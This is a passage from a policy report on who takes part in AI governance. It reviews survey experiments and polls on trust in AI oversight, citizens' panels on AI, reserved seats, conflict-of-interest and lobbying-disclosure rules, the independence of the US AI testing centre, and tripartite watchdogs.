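Experiments on AI bodies themselves are few and recent. In the closest match, *Designing for trust* (Leidorf-Tidå and König, 2026), people in Lithuania, the Netherlands, Romania and Sweden choose between ways of regulating AI that involve different stakeholders. Its April 2026 conference abstract describes the design but gives no results. Another team has asked 1,200 people in Spain to compare AI agencies whose management boards and ethics committees include different stakeholder groups. Neither experiment is about a purely advisory council like the American one.

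Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment in seven countries on broader choices, including whether governments or companies themselves should oversee AI. They found strong support for regulation, but this finding doesn't show whom people want to take part in writing the rules.

Some evidence suggests that people care less about participation when they have to give something up for it. *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement* reports two German studies in which more than 3,000 participants chose between algorithms for policing and health care. They were willing to accept less transparency and stakeholder involvement in return for small gains in effectiveness. The studies concerned the design of particular algorithms, not policymaking. Still, most experiments on membership present balance without any drawbacks,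 while a real government may have to accept slower decisions or less technical knowledge to achieve it. If people faced that choice, their preference for balance might be weaker.

### From a scenario to a real council

Survey experiments measure how people react to membership once they know about it, because every respondent is told who took part and then immediately answers questions about fairness. Outside the survey, most people will never hear of an AI advisory council, and those who do may remember one famous member. Beyers and Arras point out that people's impressions of a consultation may come more from news reports than from what happened, which could leave them open to manipulation. For example, a government could advertise a balanced committee and then take its real advice from elsewhere.

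The scenarios are also simpler than many real cases. Rasmussen and Reher's hearings had two main sides, and respondents were told what each one wanted. An AI council may include chip makers who disagree with model developers, and academics who own shares in start-ups. Critics would say that industry had captured such a council, while its chair would defend the members as experts. Respondents in the experiments mostly did not hear such arguments, and hearing them could make the effect of membership either larger or too small to notice.

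Respondents also face no consequences for saying they would accept a decision. A teacher who says in a survey that a chatbot policy is acceptable may feel differently after a term of enforcing it. Some respondents may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for, since mentioning in a story that a committee was all male tends to draw attention to that fact.

The experiments have strengths too. Similar results have appeared in several countries and on several subjects, and Rasmussen and Reher got nearly the same estimates when they included people who had failed their attention checks. We can be fairly confident that people who learn about a one-sided process think less of it. We don't know how many people learn about it, or whether they then do anything.

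None of these experiments tested the effect of giving seats to workers in a particular occupation, or compared a union's delegate with a worker chosen by a minister. Researchers could test both cheaply by showing participants descriptions of an AI council that differ only in whether a nurse sits on it and who chose her.

### Whom people trust to manage AI

Most US adults think oversight of the most capable AI systems is important. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. RAND surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 and weighted the answers to match the population. It asked respondents how important it was that these systems "be monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity", with the US government and non-profit organisations as examples. On a ten-point scale,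 78% chose 6 or more, including 48% who chose 10.

Respondents agreed much less about who should be in charge. The survey asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. They could choose private firms, the US government, a foreign government, a partnership between countries, a partnership between government and business, no oversight, or none of the above. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who named some form of management, more than half chose one of the two partnerships, while private firms and the US government each had moderate support.

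The list had no "don't know" option, so people who distrusted every option and people who had never thought about the question both had to answer "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues treat that answer as having no opinion, which is only one possibility. The wording also matters because running an AI system, regulating one and advising a regulator are different jobs. Someone might want engineers to operate a model but object to the engineers' employers writing its safety rules.

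Partnerships were popular, which fits the experiments, where people preferred a mixed group to business alone. People who chose a partnership between government and business were not asking to exclude companies, since it gives them a large role. Respondents who thought monitoring more important were less likely to choose private firms and more likely to choose a partnership between countries, even though most respondents also wanted the United States to lead the world in AI.

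Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* cites polls in which nearly eight in ten Americans called AI regulation urgent, and people trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to handle safeguards. That trust may not extend to every expert a government calls independent, because people who looked up their shareholdings might count some of them as industry.

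Polls outside the United States have asked more about policy than about who should make it. In April 2025 AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, surveyed 6,961 people online in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States. It reports that respondents do not want governments to weaken AI rules. The University of Amsterdam's *There is a mismatch between what governments decide on AI regulation* (2025) describes the same survey and argues that governments concentrate on investment and growth while citizens put their rights first. AlgoSoc adds that the EU's strategy for becoming an "AI continent" mentions citizens only six times, each time in connection with teaching them to use the technology.

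That is evidence of a gap between policy and opinion, but it does not show whether people feel unrepresented, because that depends on more than whether they agree with the policy. Polls that ask directly whether people feel represented in AI policymaking are hard to find. The RAND and AlgoSoc surveys predate the accidents of summer 2026 and the White House accord, either of which may have changed whom people trust.

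### Distrust and its causes

In the polls, many people say they want oversight, but few agree on who should provide it. Several causes other than company dominance could produce these answers, so even alongside the experiments, the polls cannot show that people distrust AI policymaking because companies dominate it.

One is worry about the technology. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared Americans' views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general between 2023 and 2025. Respondents viewed AI scientists most negatively, mainly because they thought AI research was having unintended consequences. Somebody with that worry might distrust an AI council made up entirely of professors. Political ideology predicted views of AI scientists much less well than views of climate scientists, so the partisan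 split over the environmental board may not fully carry over to AI.

Another cause is general distrust of the government. Tech Policy Press notes that trust in both the federal government and technology executives has collapsed, and that Democrats and independents were significantly less trusting of the federal government on AI safeguards. People who dislike the administration would probably distrust its AI advisers whoever they were, so changing the membership might have little effect on trust until the administration changed.

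Membership could matter a lot to the people who notice it without showing up in a poll. Suppose a business-dominated council lowers legitimacy by ten percentage points among people who know who sits on it, roughly as in Rasmussen and Reher's experiment. If one adult in 20 knows, the national average falls by half a point. A poll of 2,000 people has a margin of error of about two points, so it would almost certainly miss the change. If a scandal made half the population aware of the membership, the average would fall by five points.

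In 2019, Google announced an outside council to advise it on the ethics of AI. Its members included the president of a right-wing think tank and the chief executive of a drone company. Critics strongly opposed both appointments, and Google closed the council about a week after announcing it. The critics objected to particular people and what they stood for, which a count of members by employer would not have shown.

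## Citizens' panels and other ways to correct an unbalanced process

Google's council failed because people objected to members Google had picked. A government can avoid that kind of fight by choosing members by lottery. A citizens' panel is a group of ordinary people chosen this way to learn about an issue, deliberate and make recommendations. DemocracyNext, which promotes such panels, counts more than 1,000 worldwide, though it describes them as slow, resource-intensive and hard to run on a large scale.

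### How a lottery fills a panel

Organisers usually start by sending letters to people picked at random from an official list. The AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, sent letters to 7,000 addresses from the national statistics office for a panel on AI it held for French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 734 people answered the questionnaire in the letter and 177 of them were willing and able to give up four days.

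About 49% of those 177 had a university-level education, compared with 44% of all respondents, and 7% placed themselves clearly on the political right, compared with 11%. Organisers correct for such differences with stratified sampling, setting a target for each group and giving volunteers from underrepresented groups a better chance of selection. Suppose people under 30 make up 20% of the population but only 18 of the 177 volunteers. A representative panel of 40 would need eight of them, so each young volunteer would have a 44% chance of a place and each older volunteer a 20% chance. The final Swiss panel was 37.5% university-educated and 8% right-wing.

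The method can correct only for traits that organisers measure. People who spend two weekends discussing AI are probably more interested in it than the general public, and the Swiss members were also unusually regular voters.

Once the panel meets, experts brief it and answer questions. Facilitators then split the members into small groups so that confident speakers don't take over. The Swiss panel identified eight groups of issues in its first weekend, cut them to five on the third day and drafted proposals on the fourth, editing the text on a large screen that everyone could see. A panel normally ends with a vote and sends its recommendations to the government. Some governments promise beforehand to say which recommendations they will adopt and why.

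### Three panels on AI

The most recent of the three panels advised Snohomish County, near Seattle, on how its government should use AI. *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026), an editorial in the local newspaper, The Herald, explains that the county council voted 3–1 in July 2025 to hold a panel. News reports about officials in nearby cities using ChatGPT helped make the case for choosing AI as the subject.

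Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* describes how Civic Genius, the non-profit programme that ran the panel, recruited its members. The programme posted 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 more by hand to social services and care providers, partly to reach people without a permanent address. It chose 40 people, of whom 32 came on the first day and 29 finished. Each received $500 for about 40 hours over three weekends.

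Sanford (2026) reports in *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies* that 35 of more than 50 proposals won the support of 80% of members, the threshold for a recommendation. Members wanted the county to tell residents when they are dealing with an AI system, to leave final decisions to humans and to set up an oversight board of experts, residents and county staff. They disagreed about whether the county should be allowed to replace its employees with AI. The one unanimous recommendation was to use AI only where it is the best solution to a problem.

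Councillor Jared Mead told Sanford that the council probably could not adopt everything but he hoped to pass as much as possible. The council recognised the panel's work in July (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*), but that does not commit it to adopting anything.

Five foundations paid for the project. Payments to members came to about $14,500, but facilitators, venues and recruitment usually cost far more. A 2020 national panel on climate policy in Britain, with 108 members, cost about £520,000.

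The Swiss panel made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a label for work made by humans and a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. A university rather than a government convened the panel, so officials had less reason to respond than Snohomish County's councillors did.

Belgium held a 60-person citizens' panel on AI in 2024, while it chaired meetings of EU ministers. Mehr Demokratie's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* reports that 16,200 invitations were sent. *Citizen's panel on AI issues*, from the Permanent Representation of Belgium to the EU, says that the panel produced nine key messages in favour of responsible, ambitious and beneficial AI. Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* describes these messages as a general direction rather than highly specific measures. It is therefore hard to tell whether policymakers followed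 them, whereas anyone in Snohomish County will be able to check whether the county's chatbots identify themselves.

A lottery gives a non-union insurance clerk the same chance of an invitation as a union leader, which no labour seat does. But it represents people as residents, not as members of an occupation, so chance decides which occupations are included. The Snohomish panel happened to include a middle school teacher and a social worker, but if nurses make up 1% of adults, a panel of 40 will have no nurse about two-thirds of the time. Organisers who want to know how AI alerts work on a ward would have to invite nurses as witnesses.

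### Whether people outside the panel trust it

Panel members tend to like the experience. The Swiss members rated their final report 10.4 out of 11 on average. However, most citizens never serve on a panel, so the reactions of non-members matter more for public acceptance.

Van Dijk and Lefevere tested those reactions in *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?* (2023), a survey experiment with 3,102 Belgians. Compared with a decision by elected politicians alone, a citizens' panel raised political support when the government adopted all its recommendations and lowered it when the government adopted none. A minister who has already decided what to do may therefore be better off without a panel.

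People may also need to identify with a panel's members. In a Northern Irish survey that Pow, van Dijk and Marien published in 2020, respondents were more favourable to a panel if they saw its members as people like themselves. This is a reason to take stratified sampling seriously, but the survey can't show which opinion caused the other. Neither study was about AI, and respondents in both might never have heard of the panels otherwise.

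### Who sets the question and who briefs the panel

Organisers decide what a panel discusses. Jessica Rhodes, a panel member in Snohomish County, complained to Sanford that facilitators had been "very dismissive" of concerns about AI's environmental impact and kept steering people back to the assigned topic. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, replied that the panel had to answer the specific question the council wanted advice on. That is reasonable, since a panel that discusses everything is unlikely to produce usable rules. But a government could choose a narrow question to avoid an awkward subject.

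Random selection does not prevent information capture, because panel members who know little about a subject depend on the speakers who brief them. The speakers at the Snohomish County panel included academics, a city councillor who also works for Dell, and the chief executive of Civic Marketplace, a company that helps governments buy products and services. Civic Marketplace also supported Barrett and Greene's favourable article about the panel.

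The Swiss panel had a different version of this problem. Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center helped organise it and gave the main introduction to AI. Members finished with a more favourable view of AI than they started with, and one of their proposals was lasting public funding for AI research, which named EPFL as an example. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and universities were already the most trusted institutions in the survey before the panel, so members may well have reached the same view without him. Still, it would have been better if someone with nothing to gain had chosen the speakers. Groups with opposing interests could also choose them jointly.

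Governments can also ignore a panel or adopt only the convenient parts of its advice. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate panel "without filter". When the members met again in 2021, they gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how far it had taken their proposals into account. The European Commission claims in *Citizens help shape the EU's long-term budget* that a 2025 panel "profoundly shaped" its budget proposal, which the Commission published two months after the panel finished. But the Commission is judging its own conduct, and it may already have planned some of the policies that match the panel's advice.

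Citizens' recommendations are harder to ignore when a parliament has to debate them. Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot* describes a panel on AI in public services in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. The full state parliament debates the panel's recommendations, which then go to a committee.

A permanent panel could go further and choose its own topics. The German-speaking community in Belgium has had one since 2019. Luxembourg's Chamber of Deputies (2026) has studied the idea. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a standing British panel on AI. An Irish parliamentary committee on AI has called for a citizens' assembly, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes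 a global panel independent of AI companies and national governments. Such a panel would be harder for any one government to control, but governments would have no obligation to respond to it.

### Reserved places

A citizens' panel does not change who sits on a government's other advisory bodies or who meets ministers in private. To address industry influence more broadly, Wei and colleagues recommend combining more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding for work on AI, stricter transparency and ethics rules, more access for civil society, and procedural safeguards. These proposals respond to what 17 experts said about industry influence, so evidence on whether the remedies work has to come from other fields.

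The simplest way to get teachers or nurses onto an advisory body is a law that reserves places for them. A natural experiment in India suggests that reserved places can change policy. In West Bengal and Rajasthan, the law reserved a third of village council leaderships for women, in villages chosen at random. Chattopadhyay and Duflo found in *Women as Policy Makers* (2004) that these councils spent more on what local women most wanted, especially drinking water. But those women led their councils, and a nurse with one vote out of 20 on a national AI council would have much less power.

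A front-line worker might say less if she is the only one on a panel. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) had groups of five people discuss how to share out income. Women who were outnumbered spoke much less than their share when the group decided by majority vote, but not when it needed unanimity. The study tested gender rather than occupation, but it is still a good reason to reserve two or three places for front-line staff instead of one.

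Reserved places can also fail if officials decide who fills them. The US government once promised a place to an environmentalist, then gave it to a critic of environmental regulation. A law can prevent this by letting a professional association or union choose its representative, although workers outside that organisation will still have no say.

### Members with financial ties

Governments can ban people with financial ties from an advisory body, or let them join but make them sit out certain decisions (recusal). Both rules reduce the risk that members vote for their own profit, but they also reduce the expertise available. For example, average expertise on the Food and Drug Administration's committees fell after Congress excluded most members with financial conflicts.

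The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty takes a stricter approach by requiring governments to protect their health policies from the tobacco industry's commercial interests. This approach is easier to defend for tobacco than for AI. Health ministries want people to stop smoking and need little information from cigarette makers, while most governments want people to use AI and cannot easily test an unreleased model without its developer's help.

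The International Agency for Research on Cancer, which assesses whether substances cause cancer, uses a compromise that would suit AI better. Experts with conflicts of interest may attend its meetings as invited specialists and answer questions, but they may not draft the evaluation or vote on it. An AI body could use company engineers in the same way, provided someone else at the meeting can check their answers.

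Disclosure alone is a weaker remedy for conflicts of interest than it seems. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more than those who did not have to, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough. A council should therefore not treat a published list of shareholdings as a substitute for recusal.

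### Public logs of meetings

Since 2014 the European Commission has published records of its commissioners' and senior officials' meetings with lobbyists. Such records help outsiders see whether an agency meets companies far more often than unions. Officials may also meet a wider range of people to avoid embarrassment, but researchers have mostly used the records to count meetings rather than to test whether this happens.

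Summaries of lobbyists' arguments show what they asked for, which a list of names and dates does not. In most rulemakings at the US Federal Communications Commission, someone who lobbies the staff must usually file such a summary within two business days, and others can then respond. A similar rule would have helped the participants in the EU's code of practice who could not answer the points companies made in separate workshops. The rule's main weaknesses are vague summaries and unreported conversations, and small groups may not have time to read hundreds of filings.

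### Paying people to take part

Wealthy companies can send a salaried expert to every meeting, but a parents' group may have to ask a volunteer to take a day off work. Public money can reduce that gap. The EU funds organisations that represent consumers, workers, the environment and small firms in the drafting of technical standards, including those for the AI Act. These organisations can argue for changes to drafts in the main European committees, but only the national standards bodies can vote there.

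When groups are paid to take part, it matters who pays them and when. From 1975 the US Federal Trade Commission could pay the costs of groups that could not otherwise afford to take part in its rulemakings. Critics complained that it favoured groups that agreed with its staff, and the programme ended in the early 1980s. California's utilities regulator partly avoids this problem by paying groups that have contributed substantially to a decision, whichever side they took. But it pays them afterwards, so a group with no savings may be unable to take part.

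Payment also affects who can join. Snohomish County's $500 came to $12.50 an hour, below Washington's minimum wage of about $17. The payment may have covered childcare for some members, but someone who gave up weekend shifts to attend would have lost money.

### Government experts and their political masters

Officials who can test a company's claims have less need to trust its engineers. Evidence from American state legislatures supports this. Hertel-Fernandez found in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014) that legislatures with few staff and part-time members were more likely to pass bills written by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of companies and mostly conservative legislators. This suggests that industry's ready-made text is most attractive to people without the time or knowledge to write their own. The finding does not prove that hiring staff would reduce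 copying, because states with part-time, thinly staffed legislatures differ from others in other ways too.

In-house expertise is expensive and easy to cut. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, mainly to save money. The American centre that tests AI models receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

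The same centre also shows that a body can be independent of industry without being independent of politicians. It belongs to the Commerce Department and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who co-chairs the President's science council, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

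By then the centre had no permanent head. The government had fired one director within days of hiring him in April, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The centre had also stopped publishing its safety research, and in August Congress began to ask why.

None of this shows that anyone has changed a test result. Supporters of closer ties to the White House argue that such ties could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Critics worry that politicians could alter or suppress findings, possibly to please technology companies. On the public evidence, however, the government weakened the centre's independence, while OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

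The reported arrangement may also make it harder for the centre's senior staff to publicly contradict the government's report on AI risk, because Kratsios, whose council is preparing that report, would supervise them.

A law could protect the testers by requiring them to publish results by a fixed date and giving their director a long term. The head of the Government Accountability Office, for example, serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. Job security like this also makes an incompetent director harder to remove. A duty to publish seems less risky, as long as the testers can withhold details that would help someone misuse a model.

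### A watchdog with the regulator's powers

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed another check in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They thought regulators often get better results by cooperating with firms than by punishing every breach. If a firm fixes problems honestly and the regulator overlooks small mistakes, both avoid expensive fights. But cooperation makes capture easier, since a regulator who overlooks small mistakes may start to overlook large ones.

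Their answer, which they called tripartism, was to give a public-interest group three things:

- access to all the information that the regulator has
- a seat at the table when the regulator negotiates with the firm
- the same power as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the law.

A firm that captured the regulator would then gain much less, because the group could discover the deal and take the firm to court. To prevent firms from capturing the group too, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted other groups to be able to compete for its role.

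For AI, a consumer or digital rights organisation might see the results of government safety tests, including any results the government has chosen not to publish, and attend meetings about how a developer should fix a dangerous model. This would be a much stronger role than a seat on an advisory council.

Parts of the scheme exist elsewhere. In the Australian state of Victoria, elected safety representatives can formally order an employer to fix a hazard, although the employer can ask an inspector to review the order. In the United States, David Weil (1991) found that unionised factories received more safety inspections than non-union ones, and higher fines for breaches. Many states also have official consumer advocates who argue against electricity companies when regulators set prices. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2014) found that regulators allowed the companies slightly lower profits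 where such an advocate existed. These studies suggest that a well-informed opponent changes what regulators do, but they do not show that the changes always benefit the public, since profits can be too low to pay for maintenance.

Tripartism could fail in several ways. A group that gains supporters by winning lawsuits may sue over every small breach, and firms would then stop volunteering information. Few groups have engineers who can understand a model's test results, so most would probably need government funding. Test results can also contain trade secrets or instructions for making a weapon. A government could limit access to a few vetted staff, but whoever vetted them would then have some control over the group.

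### Token members and too many members

All of these remedies can produce participation that changes nothing. Mona Sloane and three colleagues warned of "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, first released in 2020. They were writing mainly about how companies build AI systems, and distinguished three kinds of participation. People may do work for a system, such as labelling images, often without pay or even without knowing it. Developers may consult them briefly. Or people may form a lasting partnership with the developers and share power over the result. Sloane and her colleagues argue that a company can use the first two kinds to make a system look more just than it is.

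Governments may also be tempted to include people for appearance, since a nurse's presence on an AI council may make the public more willing to accept its advice even if the other members ignored her. This risk is smaller if she sees drafts early and has paid technical help, and if the council must explain why it rejected her advice. Readers could then compare the drafts with the final report to see whether she had any influence.

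Some critics have the opposite worry, that more participants will mean delay and more chances to block a decision. Einstein, Glick and Palmer found in *Neighborhood Defenders* (2019) that residents who spoke at planning meetings in Massachusetts were older and more likely to own their homes than other local people, and that most opposed new housing. This was partly because the meetings were open to anyone, which favoured people with the most time and the strongest objections. Choosing participants by lottery largely avoids that problem, but reserving places for organisations does not, because an organisation can fill its place with its most determined opponent of change.

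In *Assessing Consensus* (1997), Cary Coglianese compared federal rules that agencies had negotiated with stakeholders to rules they had written in the usual way. At the Environmental Protection Agency, the negotiated rules took about as long and were no less likely to end up in court. These results count against the argument, often made by supporters of wider participation, that talking to everybody early prevents lawsuits later. They are also a fair reason not to expect a larger council to save time, although they provide little evidence about whether the negotiated rules were better.

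A council can limit delay with a deadline and a majority vote, so that no member has a veto. But in the experiment by Karpowitz and colleagues, outnumbered women spoke least under majority rule. A council can keep the majority vote and partly solve this problem by having the chair ask each member for an opinion before anyone proposes a text. With 20 members and three minutes each, that takes an hour.
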